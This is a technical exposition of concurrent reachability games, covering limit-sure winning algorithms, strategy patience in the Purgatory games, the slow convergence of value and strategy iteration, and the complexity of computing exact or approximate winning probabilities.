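Let U be the set that the algorithm returns. In its last round, the algorithm removed every state of U \ R, one at a time, as limit-escape. Let t₀, t₁, …, tₙ be these states in order of removal, and let Vᵢ = {tᵢ, …, tₙ}. Each tᵢ is limit-escape with respect to Vᵢ and U, so player 1 has a labelling at tᵢ.

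Player 1 cannot use the same ε in every state. The play may go from tᵢ to states that the algorithm removed later and return to tᵢ many times before it leaves Vᵢ. Each detour carries a risk, and these risks add up. He can keep the total small by making the risks in those states much smaller than his chance of leaving Vᵢ from tᵢ. De Alfaro and colleagues therefore set ε₀ = ε and εᵢ₊₁ = εᵢ^(M+2), and player 1 uses εᵢ in place of ε at state tᵢ.

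We can now prove that there are constants Kᵢ such that, for small ε, the play leaves Vᵢ without leaving U with probability at least 1 − Kᵢεᵢ, from every state of Vᵢ and against every strategy of player 2. The proof starts with i = n and works down to i = 0. Player 1's strategy is memoryless, so it is enough to consider replies in which player 2 always plays the same move at each state. Let j be the label of her move at tᵢ. On each visit to tᵢ:

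- The play moves out of Vᵢ but stays in U with probability at least δεᵢʲ/(2M). The bound for leaving from the previous proof applies, and the pair of moves behind it carries no risk, because a move that risks capture against hers has a higher label.
- Capture has probability at most Mεᵢʲ⁺¹.
- If the play goes from tᵢ to a state in Vᵢ₊₁, it fails to come out again within U with probability at most Kᵢ₊₁εᵢ₊₁. In the worst case it comes out at tᵢ and player 1 has to start again.

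The play keeps returning to tᵢ until it either leaves Vᵢ successfully or fails. The total probability of failure is at most the chance of failure per visit divided by the chance of success per visit:

(Mεᵢʲ⁺¹ + Kᵢ₊₁εᵢ^(M+2)) / (δεᵢʲ/(2M)) ≤ (2M/δ) · (M + Kᵢ₊₁) · εᵢ.

The inequality holds because j is less than M. We can therefore set Kᵢ = (2M/δ)(M + Kᵢ₊₁), with Kₙ₊₁ = 0 because there are no later states at tₙ. For i = 0, leaving V₀ = U \ R without leaving U means reaching the target, so Player 1 wins with probability at least 1 − K₀ε from every state of U. He can make ε as small as he likes.

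The exponents in this strategy grow with every state, so its probabilities can become tiny. *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience*, by Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen, proves that some games require probabilities this small. The algorithm does not have to write them out, because the labels and the order of the states determine them.

Powers of ε are also useful when the value is below 1. Frederiksen and Miltersen prove in *Monomial Strategies for Concurrent Reachability Games and Other Stochastic Games* that in every concurrent reachability game, player 1 can come within ε of the value with a memoryless monomial strategy. In such a strategy, all probabilities, except possibly one in each state, have the form c · ε^d, where d is a whole number. Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) also reduce strategies to their exponents in *Limit-sure Winning in Team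 Games without Shared Randomness*, for teams whose members cannot toss a common coin. Deciding whether such a team wins limit-surely is NP-complete.

### Player 2's spoiling strategy

It remains to show that every state the algorithm removes has a value below 1. Player 2 uses the following memoryless strategy:

- at a state in Cₖ, she chooses uniformly among the moves that have no label with respect to Cₖ and Uₖ;
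- at any other state, she chooses uniformly among all her moves.

The proof is by induction on the round in which the algorithm removes a state. Suppose that, against this strategy, player 1 wins with probability at most q < 1 from every state outside Uₖ.

If the play is in Cₖ, he has to leave Cₖ to reach the target. By the argument about unlabelled moves, in every round the probability of leaving Uₖ is at least κ = δ/M times the probability of leaving Cₖ. The same is true of the whole stay in Cₖ. If r is the probability that the play ever leaves Cₖ, then it leaves Uₖ at that moment with probability at least κr, and player 1 wins with probability at most

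r(1 − κ) + κrq = r(1 − κ(1 − q)) ≤ 1 − κ(1 − q) < 1.

For k = 0 there are no states outside U₀, so the play never leaves C₀. The states in C₀ therefore have value 0.

The algorithm uses Safe₁ to remove the other states in round k, because from them player 1 cannot be certain of keeping the play in Uₖ and away from Cₖ. If player 2 chooses uniformly among all her moves, the play enters Cₖ or leaves Uₖ within |S| rounds of play with probability at least (δ/M)^|S|. Once that happens, player 1's probability of winning is below 1 by a fixed margin, so his probability of winning from the removed states is also below 1 by a fixed margin.

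There are finitely many states, so a single bound below 1 holds for all the states the algorithm removes. This proves that the algorithm is correct and that player 2 has a memoryless spoiling strategy. She may have to randomise, for example in one-round left-or-right, where player 1 would win with certainty if he knew her window.

Simple strategies also suffice for both players in the branching games of Etessami and colleagues, where the players influence a growing population. A player needs only one distribution for each type of member and each ε to win limit-surely, and the opponent's spoiling strategy has the same form.

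### Quadratic time

A naive program would label the moves of every remaining state again each time it removes a state from V. De Alfaro and colleagues avoid this repetition. As long as Uₖ stays the same, removing a state from V can only add edges from player 1's moves to player 2's. A labelled move therefore never loses its label, and the program can continue from where it stopped. It keeps

- for each state, a list of the table entries that lead to it;
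- for each move of player 1, a counter of the incoming edges from unlabelled moves;
- for each state, a counter of player 2's unlabelled moves.

When the program removes a state t from V, it goes through the entries that lead to t. Each entry, for a state s and moves a and b, gives an edge from a to b at s. If a has a label and b does not, the program labels b and lowers the counter of every player 1 move with an edge from b. When a move's counter reaches zero, the program labels that move and then the moves its edges lead to. Once all of player 2's moves at s have labels, the program queues s for removal.

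The program handles each entry, edge and move at most once, so it computes Cₖ in linear time. Safe₁ also takes linear time. As in the almost-sure algorithm, there are at most as many rounds as states, so the total time is quadratic. The labelling must restart in each round because moves that were safe may become risky when Uₖ shrinks.

The counters show only which moves have labels. To find the numbers for player 1's strategy, the program can repeat the labelling for each state when it removes that state in the last round. This adds only linear time.

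### The three notions side by side

| | Sure | Almost-sure | Limit-sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | linear | quadratic | quadratic |
| Player 1's winning strategy | deterministic and memoryless | memoryless | memoryless, one for each ε |
| Player 2's spoiling strategy | memoryless | counting | memoryless |
| Time to target | at most the number of states | unbounded | unbounded |
| Expected time to target | bounded | bounded | unbounded |

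The rows for strategies list the kinds of strategy that are enough in every game. All of these strategies may need to randomise, except player 1's strategy for sure winning. The rows for time give the worst case among the states that are winning in each sense. In 2014, *Qualitative Analysis of Concurrent Mean-payoff Games* still gave quadratic time as the best known bound for almost-sure winning.

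The expected time to reach R is unbounded for limit-sure winning because player 1 can guarantee a finite expected time only from the states in Almost(R), which do not include "hiding".

For almost-sure winning, player 2 may have to count the rounds, but *Beyond Optimality* (Asadi, Brice and Henzinger, 2026) describes such a strategy more simply. In hide-or-run, she secretly tosses a fair coin before the game. If it lands heads, she never throws, and if it lands tails, she throws with probability ½ in each round. Like her counting strategy, this gives her a positive chance of throwing in any given round and a positive chance of never throwing.

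The mixture is not memoryless, even though both of its strategies are, because the longer she has waited, the more likely it is that the coin landed heads. If she has not yet thrown, she throws in round n with probability 1/(2ⁿ + 2), which is ¼, then 1/6, then 1/10 and so on. Asadi and colleagues prove that a mixture of two memoryless strategies is enough in every concurrent reachability game where player 2 can hold player 1 strictly below the value. Player 2 tosses a separate secret coin for each state before the game starts.

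Player 1's memoryless strategies are no longer enough if he has to reach the target again and again. Suppose that each time he gets home, he has to go back to the hill, where player 2 has a new snowball, and that he wants to get home infinitely often. If he always runs with the same probability and she always throws, she eventually hits him with probability 1. De Alfaro and Henzinger solve this by letting him run less often after each return. After k returns, he runs with probability

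pₖ = 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/2^(k+1)).

The product of all the factors 1 − pₖ is 1 − ε, so he gets home infinitely often with probability at least 1 − ε. This strategy needs unlimited memory, because he has to count his returns.

### Where the notions coincide

In a deterministic turn-based game, all three notions coincide. From every state outside Sure(R), as the section on sure winning showed, player 2 can keep the play away from the target forever. Such a state has value 0, and every state in Sure(R) has value 1, so

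Sure(R) = Almost(R) = Limit(R).

This also proves a *0-1 law* that every state in a deterministic turn-based game has value 0 or 1. Both assumptions are necessary. One-round left-or-right is deterministic but not turn-based, and its value is ½. A state from which a coin toss leads to the target or to a losing state also has value ½. It is turn-based, since neither player has a choice there, but not deterministic.

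In turn-based games with random transitions, almost-sure and limit-sure winning still coincide. The previous section proved this using Markov decision processes. The labelling gives another proof, which starts from a state where at most one player has a choice.

- If player 2 has only one move b, then every risky move of player 1 has an edge from b and can only get a label after b does. So b gets its label from a riskless move, in round 0, or not at all.
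- If player 1 has only one move a, then only a can give labels to player 2's moves. If a is risky, no move ever gets a label. If it is not, all the moves it can defeat get label 0, and there is no other move of his to add further labels.

A state is therefore limit-escape only if all of player 2's moves have label 0. This is exactly the condition for safe escape, since player 1 can then choose uniformly among his riskless moves. The two algorithms remove the same states in every round, so Almost(R) = Limit(R). Sure winning can still differ. If a state leads to the target with probability ½ and back to itself otherwise, the play reaches the target with probability 1, but not surely.

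*Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (2018) notes that almost-sure and limit-sure winning also coincide in turn-based games with parity conditions, goals that depend on which states the play visits infinitely often. But they can differ if player 1 must also satisfy a second parity condition surely, even if he is the only player.

In a concurrent game with deterministic transitions, the notions of winning coincide wherever player 1 does not need to randomise. If he fixes a deterministic strategy, player 2 can produce any play possible against it by choosing her moves. If one of these plays avoids the target, she can reduce his probability of winning to 0. So a deterministic strategy that guarantees any positive probability of winning wins surely.

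*Bounded Rationality in Concurrent Parity Games* proves that almost-sure and limit-sure winning are also the same if player 1 can use only probabilities with a limited denominator. In hide-or-run, for example, suppose the limit is 100. In the first round in which player 1 might run, he runs with probability at least 0.01, and player 2 can throw in that round. Player 1 can therefore guarantee winning with probability 0.99, but no more.

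## How small the probabilities must be

The limit-sure algorithm finds the states of value 1 in quadratic time, along with labels for ranking player 1's moves. To play, he has to turn the labels into probabilities, which can be too small for any computer to store their digits or for any player to wait for the unlikely moves to come up.

The *patience* of a memoryless strategy measures how small its probabilities are. It is 1/p, where p is the smallest non-zero probability that the strategy uses. This is the usual measure, and it goes back to Everett. A deterministic strategy has patience 1, and a strategy that randomizes only by flipping a fair coin has patience 2. If player 1 makes a move with probability p in every round, he waits 1/p rounds for it on average.

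In hide-or-run, running with probability q in every round guarantees player 1 a winning probability of exactly 1 − q, so winning with probability 1 − ε requires a patience of 1/ε.

More moves in a single state require more patience. Suppose that each player in the game with three labels instead chooses a number from 0 to m − 1. As before, player 1 reaches the target if the numbers are equal, loses if his is higher, and plays another round if his is lower. Let Tⱼ be the probability that he chooses j or higher. If player 2 always chooses j, a round ends the game with probability Tⱼ and ends it in a loss with probability Tⱼ₊₁, so he loses with probability Tⱼ₊₁/Tⱼ. To win with probability 1 − ε, he must keep all these ratios at or below ε. Since T₀ = 1, he can choose m − 1 with probability at most ε^(m−1). This probability must still be positive, because otherwise player 2 could choose m − 1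 in every round and he would never reach the target.

The patience he needs is therefore (1/ε)^(m−1), and he attains it by making every ratio equal to ε. With ten moves and ε = 0.01, this is 10¹⁸. At a million rounds per second, he would wait more than 30,000 years on average to play his highest number. This probability is still easy to write with 18 decimal places, but games with several states can require probabilities that are too long to write.

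### The Purgatory games

Hansen and colleagues built such games by stacking copies of hide-or-run. Player 1, Dante, starts on the lowest of n terraces of Purgatory. On each terrace, player 2 hides a coin heads or tails up, and Dante guesses which side is up.

| Player 1 guesses | Player 2 hides | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | next terrace |
| heads | tails | terrace 1 |
| tails | tails | next terrace |
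| tails | heads | lost |

Paradise, the target, is above terrace n. Guessing heads is like hiding and guessing tails is like running, because only a wrong guess of tails loses the game. After a wrong guess of heads, player 1 loses all his progress.

Every terrace has value 1. The limit-sure algorithm removes terrace n first, because play can go straight from there to the target. It then removes terrace n − 1, and so on down to terrace 1. On each terrace, heads gets label 0 and tails gets label 1.

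Suppose player 1 has fixed his probabilities on the lower terraces and, in the worst case, fails to get past them with probability f. On the next terrace he guesses tails with probability q. Let x = f + q − fq, the probability that he fails on the lower terraces, guesses tails on the next one, or both. Player 2 then has two options on the next terrace.

- If she always hides heads, he gets past only if he clears the lower terraces and then guesses heads. He fails with probability x.
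- If she always hides tails, each attempt fails with probability f and succeeds with probability x − f. Otherwise he guesses heads, falls back to terrace 1 and runs the same risk again. Overall he fails with probability f/x.

The product of x and f/x is f, so the larger of the two is at least √f. He can make both equal √f by choosing q so that x = √f. To keep his overall probability of failure at most ε, he must therefore keep his probability of failure on the lower terraces at most ε². The same argument gives a bound of ε⁴ for the terraces below those, then ε⁸, and so on. With n terraces, he must guess tails on terrace 1 with a positive probability of at most ε^(2^(n−1)).

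For ε = 0.1, the best probabilities of guessing tails are:

| Terraces | On terrace 1 | On terrace 2 | On terrace 3 | Expected rounds if player 2 always hides tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | – | – | 10 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0909 | – | 1,111 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0909 | about 11 million |

In the game with two terraces, if player 2 hides heads on both, player 1 loses with probability 0.01 + 0.99 · 0.0909 = 0.1. If she hides heads on the first and tails on the second, each attempt loses with probability 0.01 and succeeds with probability 0.99 · 0.0909 = 0.09, so he again loses with probability 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1. With three terraces, he must fail on the first two with probability at most 0.01, so he plays those two with the two-terrace strategy for ε = 0.01.

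With seven terraces, the probability on terrace 1 is 10⁻⁶⁴. With 40 terraces, it has about 550 billion decimal places, even though the game's transition table has only 162 entries.

The theorem of Hansen and colleagues gives nearly the same bound: for ε < ½, every memoryless strategy that wins from terrace 1 with probability at least 1 − ε has patience at least

((1 − ε)/ε²)^(2^(n−2)).

This growth is doubly exponential, because n appears in the exponent of an exponent. Accepting a lower probability of winning helps Player 1 little. To win with probability 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is a whole number from 1 to n − 3, he still needs a patience of at least 2^(2^(n−ℓ−2)). Halving the target probability lowers this bound only as much as removing one terrace would. With 20 terraces, winning with probability 1/8 requires a patience with more than 9,800 digits.

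Hansen and colleagues also proved an upper bound that is doubly exponential in the total number of moves. It applies to both players in every concurrent reachability game with deterministic transitions. The worst case for these games is therefore doubly exponential, as in Purgatory, although the upper and lower bounds are far apart for any particular game.

### Whether memory can replace small probabilities

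Player 1 cannot do better in hide-or-run by watching player 2 and adapting to her, because she can still throw in the first round in which he might run. His probability of running in that round must therefore be at most ε.

Hansen and colleagues proved that their bound for Purgatory also holds for strategies that use memory. Every strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − ε must, after some history, give some move a non-zero probability of at most (ε²/(1 − ε))^(2^(n−2)).

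A player who needs small probabilities to win also needs many rounds, even with memory. Suppose that every strategy of player 1 that guarantees a winning probability of δ uses some non-zero probability of at most μ. Then no strategy guarantees a win within T rounds with probability δ + μT. If one did, we could delete all moves that it makes with probability at most μ and scale up the others. The original strategy makes a deleted move within T rounds with probability at most μT, so the trimmed strategy would still guarantee a winning probability of δ. But all its non-zero probabilities would be greater than μ, which contradicts the assumption.

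Hansen and colleagues applied this to seven terraces with one guess per day. If player 1 wants to reach Paradise with probability at least ¾, player 2 can make the expected length of the game at least 2 · 10²⁵ years. Even at one guess per nanosecond, the game would take more than 200 billion years (the universe is about 14 billion years old). They suggest that in practice player 1 could toss a fair coin on every terrace, which takes him to Paradise within a week with probability 1/128.

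### Player 2's probabilities

The value of Purgatory is 1, so all of player 2's strategies are equally good. In a game with value below 1, she can keep player 1's probability of winning below 1 by some fixed margin if she chooses uniformly among a few moves, as the limit-sure algorithm showed. But to hold him close to the value, she too may need doubly exponential patience, as Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen proved in *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Safety Games* (2017).

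The longer version, *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (2015), analyses their example, the Purgatory Duel. Before each climb, a fair coin decides which player climbs and which one hides the coins. A climber who gets past the last terrace wins, and one who wrongly guesses tails loses. After a wrong guess of heads, the players toss the fair coin again. If the game never ends, player 2 wins.

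The value before the toss is ½, by symmetry. When player 1 is the climber, the last terrace is therefore this matrix game:

| | hide heads | hide tails |
|---|---|---|
| guess heads | 1 | ½ |
| guess tails | 0 | 1 |

The formula for 2×2 matrices gives a value of ⅔, and player 1 guesses tails with probability ⅓. For the terrace below, ⅔ replaces both 1s in the matrix, so the value falls to 8/15 and the probability of tails to 1/5. On the next three terraces down, the probabilities of tails are 1/17, 1/257 and 1/65,537. Each denominator is one more than a power of 2, and that power is squared with each terrace down. Player 2 uses the same probabilities when she climbs.

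She cannot avoid the risk by always guessing heads. Player 1 would then hide tails on each of her climbs, which returns play to the toss. On his own climbs he would play a good Purgatory strategy, and he would win with probability close to 1. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that for every ε < ⅓, every memoryless strategy of either player that comes within ε of the value has doubly exponential patience. This is surprising for player 2, because she has a deterministic, memoryless optimal strategy in each half of the duel on its own.

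The patience she needs depends on how many different values the states of the game have:

| Different values | Player 1's patience | Player 2's patience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | linear | 1 |
| 2 | doubly exponential | 1 |
| 3, or any fixed number | doubly exponential | exponential |
| no limit | doubly exponential | doubly exponential |

If the states of a game take only two values, those values must be 0 and 1. From states of value 0, the safety player can keep the play out of the target without randomising, and from states of value 1 her choice of strategy makes no difference. With three values, she may need very small probabilities. Chatterjee and colleagues compress the duel into a game with one non-absorbing state, in which both players need patience exponential in the number of moves. In an ordinary matrix game, which lasts one round, patience logarithmic in the number of moves is enough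 to come close to the value.

### Why the standard iterations are slow

Purgatory is also a hard case for the two standard ways of approximating values. One is value iteration, whose estimate after k steps is the highest probability with which player 1 can guarantee to win within k rounds. The other is strategy iteration, which Chatterjee and colleagues adapted to reachability games:

1. Start with the strategy that chooses uniformly among all moves in every state.
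2. Compute player 2's best reply and player 1's resulting probability of winning from each state.
3. Build each state's matrix game from these probabilities. Wherever its value is higher than the current probability, switch to an optimal distribution for that matrix.
4. Return to step 2.

Strategy iteration is always at least as close to the value as value iteration after the same number of steps, because it evaluates each strategy over the whole infinite game. For several years nobody knew how fast either method converges. *Termination Criteria for Solving Concurrent Safety and Reachability Games* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2008) still described strategy improvement as "generally practical".

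Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen (2010), in *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration*, settled the question with a version of Purgatory that has N terraces and m numbers to guess from. A correct guess leads up, a guess that is too high loses, and one that is too low leads back to terrace 1. All terraces have value 1, but:

- if N is even, fewer than 2^(m^(N/2)) steps of value iteration give an estimate of at most 3m^(−N/2) for terrace 1;
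- if N is large enough, fewer than 2^(m^(N/4)) steps of strategy iteration give an estimate below 4m^(−N/2).

With 20 terraces and two numbers, for example, the true value is 1, but value iteration still gives at most 0.003 after 10³⁰⁰ steps. The paper says that both methods need doubly exponentially many steps for any "non-trivial approximation", which here means an estimate above some fixed constant such as 0.01. Even a rough estimate therefore takes a very long time, and until then a program that always answered 0 would do almost as well.

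Hansen and colleagues also ran strategy iteration on the original game with seven terraces:

| Steps | Estimate for terrace 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.069 |
| 10,000 | 0.134 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.194 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.248 |

They stopped there because ordinary floating-point numbers could no longer represent the strategies.

Patience explains why both methods are slow. Suppose player 1 has a strategy of patience L that comes within ε of the value, in a game with deterministic transitions and N non-absorbing states. Against a best reply, every N rounds bring the play, with probability at least L^(−N), either to the target or to a state from which player 2 can prevent player 1 from ever reaching it. After kN · L^N rounds, value iteration is therefore within ε + e^(−k) of the value. Value iteration is slow in Purgatory, so no strategy of moderate patience comes close to the value there.

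Strategy iteration is slow because the patience of its strategies grows slowly. In the generalised Purgatory games, the strategy after t steps has patience at most e · m · t, where e ≈ 2.718, so reaching doubly exponential patience takes doubly exponentially many steps.

A matching upper bound holds for every game with deterministic transitions, N non-absorbing states and m ≥ 2 moves per player in each state. On such a game, both methods come within ε after at most (1/ε)^(m^(cN)) steps, where c is a constant.

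### Labels instead of digits

An algorithm can find player 1's winning strategies in quadratic time, even though their probabilities have exponentially many digits, because it never writes the digits. For 40 terraces, it returns the order in which it removed them and a label for each of player 1's 80 moves. As Hansen and colleagues note in the Purgatory paper, this amounts to a symbolic strategy in which player 1 guesses tails on each terrace with probability εᵢ, where each εᵢ is sufficiently smaller than the one before. Similarly, 10^(−2³⁹) is a short expression for a number with about 550 billion decimal places.

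In the worst case, an algorithm needs exponential time to print the probabilities as fractions or decimals, and exponential space to store them in that form during the computation. According to Asadi and Chatterjee, this rules out the classical method of guessing a good strategy and then checking it, unless the guess is written in a more compact notation.

Player 1 can carry out a symbolic strategy without writing down its probabilities. Hansen and colleagues show that he wins Purgatory with probability at least 1 − ε if he guesses tails on terrace i with probability ε^(2^(n−i+1)). For ε = ½, this probability is 2^(−K), where K = 2^(n−i+1). In each round he can toss a fair coin until it shows tails or he has tossed K heads in a row, and guess tails only if he gets the K heads. This takes fewer than two tosses on average. With 40 terraces, K is at most 2⁴⁰, so he can count the tosses with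 41 bits.

The main obstacle is the waiting time. If player 2 always hides tails, player 1 has to toss K heads in a row to leave terrace 1. Anyone using a limit-sure strategy therefore needs to know its patience as well as that the value is 1. In hide-or-run, winning with probability 0.99 takes at most 100 rounds on average, which may be acceptable. In Purgatory with seven terraces, even a winning probability of ¾ takes too long to achieve in practice.

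T steps of value iteration give the highest probability of winning within T rounds that player 1 can guarantee. With seven terraces and seven rounds, he has to guess correctly every time. The highest probability he can guarantee is then 1/128, so no strategy does better than flipping a fair coin.

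## Computing the exact or approximate winning probability

The polynomial-time algorithms find the states of value 1, but they do not distinguish a state of value 0.9 from one of value 0.1. Three problems concern v(s) itself.

- The exact problem: given a fraction α, is v(s) at least α?
- The approximation problem: given an error ε, compute a number within ε of v(s).
- The promise problem: given α, ε and a promise that v(s) is either at least α + ε or at most α − ε, decide which of the two holds.

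The input size for these problems includes every digit of the transition probabilities, α and ε. An error of 2⁻ᴮ takes about B bits to write, so a polynomial-time approximation algorithm must produce B correct binary digits in time polynomial in B.

An algorithm for the exact problem would also solve the approximation problem, because we could run it with α = ½, then ¼ or ¾, and so on. An approximation to within ε/2 solves the promise problem. It may not solve the exact problem, because the value can be so close to α that no approximation that is feasible to compute can distinguish the two.

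### A value that is not a fraction

In a turn-based game, both players have optimal strategies that are deterministic and memoryless. Once the players fix these strategies, the winning probabilities solve a system of linear equations with rational coefficients, so the values are fractions with polynomially many digits.

Simultaneous moves can produce irrational values. Suppose it is so cold in hide-or-run that whenever player 1 hides and player 2 waits, he loses with probability ½, and otherwise they play another round. With x for the value of the hiding state, the matrix is

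| | wait | throw |
|---|---|---|
| hide | x/2 | 1 |
| run | 1 | 0 |

The formula for 2×2 matrices gives x = 2/(4 − x), or x² − 4x + 2 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is x = 2 − √2, about 0.586.

Player 1 attains this value by running with probability √2 − 1, about 0.414, in every round. If player 2 throws, he survives with probability 0.586. If she always waits, he runs home in a given round with probability 0.414 and freezes with probability 0.293, so he wins with probability 0.414/0.707, which is again 0.586. This value is irrational, so it cannot be written as a fraction or a finite decimal, and the exact problem is therefore only to compare the value with α.

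### Sums of square roots

The square-root-sum problem is to decide, given whole numbers d₁, …, dₙ and k, whether √d₁ + … + √dₙ is at most k. It comes up in computational geometry, where lengths are often square roots. A program can compute each root to any number of digits, but nobody has proved that a polynomial number of digits is always enough to decide the comparison. Whether the problem is even in NP is a long-standing open question.

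Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 2008 that the exact problem for concurrent reachability games is at least as hard. The cold version of hide-or-run shows how a game can encode such a sum. Let the players continue with probability p instead of ½ after a round of hiding and waiting. The equation becomes x = 1/(2 − px), and its solution between 0 and 1 is

x = (1 − √(1 − p))/p.

Choose a whole number M larger than all the roots and, for each dᵢ, build a copy of the game with pᵢ = 1 − dᵢ/M². Its value xᵢ satisfies pᵢxᵢ = 1 − √dᵢ/M. (The cold game above is the case d = 2, M = 2.) Now add a starting state that leads to copy i with probability pᵢ/P, where P is the sum of all the pᵢ. The value of this state is

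(n − (√d₁ + … + √dₙ)/M)/P,

which is at least (n − k/M)/P exactly when the sum of the roots is at most k. An algorithm for the exact problem would therefore solve the square-root-sum problem too.

### A game that multiplies

In November 2026, Asadi and Chatterjee strengthened this result using straight-line programs. Each step of such a program produces 0, 1, or the sum, difference or product of two earlier results. Short programs can compute enormous numbers. For example, starting from 2 and squaring 40 times gives a number with more than 300 billion digits. PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether a program's final result is positive, and the square-root-sum problem reduces to it.

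Asadi and Chatterjee turn each straight-line program into a game in which every play ends in one of two absorbing states, "win" (the target) or "lose". They work with the centred value of a state s, 2v(s) − 1, which is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing and so lies between −1 and 1. The arithmetic on these values needs three constructions.

- To negate a centred value, copy the game, exchange the two players' roles, and exchange "win" and "lose".
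- To average two centred values a and b, toss a fair coin. One round of left-or-right can replace the coin, because the matrix with rows a, b and b, a has value (a + b)/2.
- To multiply two centred values, add a state in which both players have to randomise. The result is ab/8.

A matrix that multiplies in this way is easy to write down. Let A and B be states with centred values a and b, and let −A and −B be their negated copies. The entries give the probabilities of the next states:

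| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| up | win ½, A ¼, −B ¼ | lose ½, A ¼, B ¼ |
| down | lose ½, −A ¼, −B ¼ | win ½, −A ¼, B ¼ |

The centred payoffs are ½ + (a − b)/4 and −½ + (a + b)/4 in the top row, and −½ − (a + b)/4 and ½ − (a − b)/4 in the bottom row. Both entries on the main diagonal are larger than both of the others, so there is no saddle point and the 2×2 formula applies. Its denominator is 2, because the terms in a and b cancel. Its numerator is ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/16 = ab/4, so the value is ab/8.

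The numbers in a straight-line program can be far too large for a centred value. Asadi and Chatterjee therefore represent each number z by two states, whose centred values N and D have the ratio N/D = z. The following choices work:

| Step | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z₁ · z₂ | N₁N₂/8 | D₁D₂/8 |
| z₁ + z₂ | (N₁D₂ + N₂D₁)/16 | D₁D₂/16 |
| z₁ − z₂ | (N₁D₂ − N₂D₁)/16 | D₁D₂/16 |

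The denominators are always positive, so the numerator has the same sign as z. Since z is a whole number, it is positive exactly when z − 1 is at least 0, that is, when the numerator state for z − 1 has value at least ½. The game has only a few states for each step of the program, yet after 40 squarings the denominators have shrunk to numbers with about a trillion decimal places, and the values can differ from ½ by equally small amounts.

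The exact problem is therefore PosSLP-hard. It remains PosSLP-hard even when all transitions are deterministic, each player has two moves, α is ½ and every play ends, so the difficulty does not come from infinite plays.

### Real numbers as witnesses

The exact problem also has upper bounds on its complexity, stated in terms of two problems about real numbers. The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether some real numbers satisfy a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients. The universal theory is the problem of deciding whether all real numbers satisfy a given condition of this kind. Both problems can be solved using polynomial memory.

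Player 2's side gives one of the bounds. As the proof of determinacy showed, she can hold player 1 below α from s exactly when there are a number u(t) between 0 and 1 for every state t, equal to 1 on the target, and a memoryless strategy for her such that

- u(s) < α;
- in every state outside the target, whatever move player 1 chooses, the expected value of u after the round is at most its current value.

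These are polynomial inequalities in u and her probabilities, so "v(s) < α" is an existential statement and its negation, "v(s) ≥ α", is a universal one. Etessami and Yannakakis obtained this bound in 2008.

Reversing the inequalities does not give a witness for player 1, because the expected value of u can stay high even in a play that never reaches the target. This happens in the original hide-or-run game when player 1 always hides.

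Asadi and Chatterjee avoid this by discounting, so that reaching the target after k rounds is worth λᵏ for some λ just below 1. If he always hides and she always waits, u must now satisfy u ≤ λu, which rules out every positive u. Discounting also lowers the value slightly. If v(s) differs from the fraction α, it differs by at least some η > 0 that depends only on the size of the input. They choose λ so close to 1 that the discounted value is within η/4 of v(s), and compare the discounted value with α − η/2. If v(s) ≥ α, the discounted value is at least α − η/4. Otherwise v(s) is at most α − η and the discounted value is at most α − 3η/4, so the comparison correctly decides whether v(s) ≥ α. η can be doubly exponentially small, but a short list of equations defines it by repeated squaring.

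"v(s) ≥ α" is therefore also an existential statement, so the exact problem reduces to both theories.

*∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026) gives a further bound by proving that the existential theory of the reals lies in the counting hierarchy. ChatGPT produced the proof over a series of conversations ending on September 29. The first level of the counting hierarchy contains the problems of deciding whether more than half of the possible runs of a randomised polynomial-time program accept. At each higher level, the program may also query an oracle for the level below. Meiburg places the existential theory in the fourth level. OpenAI released a similar proof a week later that places it in the 26th.

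The exact problem reduces to the existential theory of the reals, so it belongs to the fourth level too. PosSLP was already known to be in the hierarchy.

### Guessing a strategy and checking it

The obvious way to approximate the winning probability is to guess a good memoryless strategy for each player and check what it guarantees. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdziński claimed in 2004 that, for every fixed ε, this puts the promise problem in both NP (where a short certificate can prove every "yes") and coNP (where one can prove every "no"). Etessami and Yannakakis found an error in the proof. Later work on patience showed that good strategies can be exponentially long when written out in full.

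Frederiksen and Miltersen shortened the strategies in 2013 by writing each probability as a floating-point number m · 2ˣ, with the exponent x in binary. The guess is then short enough, but checking it is still hard. Once player 1's strategy is fixed, player 2 faces a Markov decision process with extremely small probabilities, and the check has to cover her exponentially many deterministic replies. For this step, Frederiksen and Miltersen used an NP oracle, a subroutine that immediately answers any question in NP.

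Asadi and Chatterjee removed the oracle by proving that the approximation problem is in TFNP, the class of search problems in which every input has a short solution that a program can check in polynomial time. The promise problem, now with ε as part of the input, is in both NP and coNP, so it cannot be NP-complete unless NP equals coNP, which most researchers doubt.

### Checking bounds with one round

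The certificate contains bounds on what each strategy guarantees, together with the strategies themselves. In the cold game, suppose player 1 runs with probability 0.4 and the certificate gives 0.57 as a lower bound for the hiding state. The check plays one round and uses the bound itself as the payoff for continuing:

- if player 2 waits, he gets 0.4 + 0.6 · ½ · 0.57 = 0.571;
- if she throws, he gets 0.6.

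Both numbers are at least 0.57, so the bound holds. If he expects at least 0.57 after one more round, he expects at least 0.57 after any number of rounds. In this game, his strategy also makes sure that play ends.

For an upper bound, let player 2 throw with probability 0.4 and take 0.6 as the candidate bound. If player 1 hides, he gets 0.4 + 0.6 · ½ · 0.6 = 0.58, and if he runs, he gets 0.6. Neither exceeds 0.6, so the value lies between 0.57 and 0.6. The check needed only a few multiplications.

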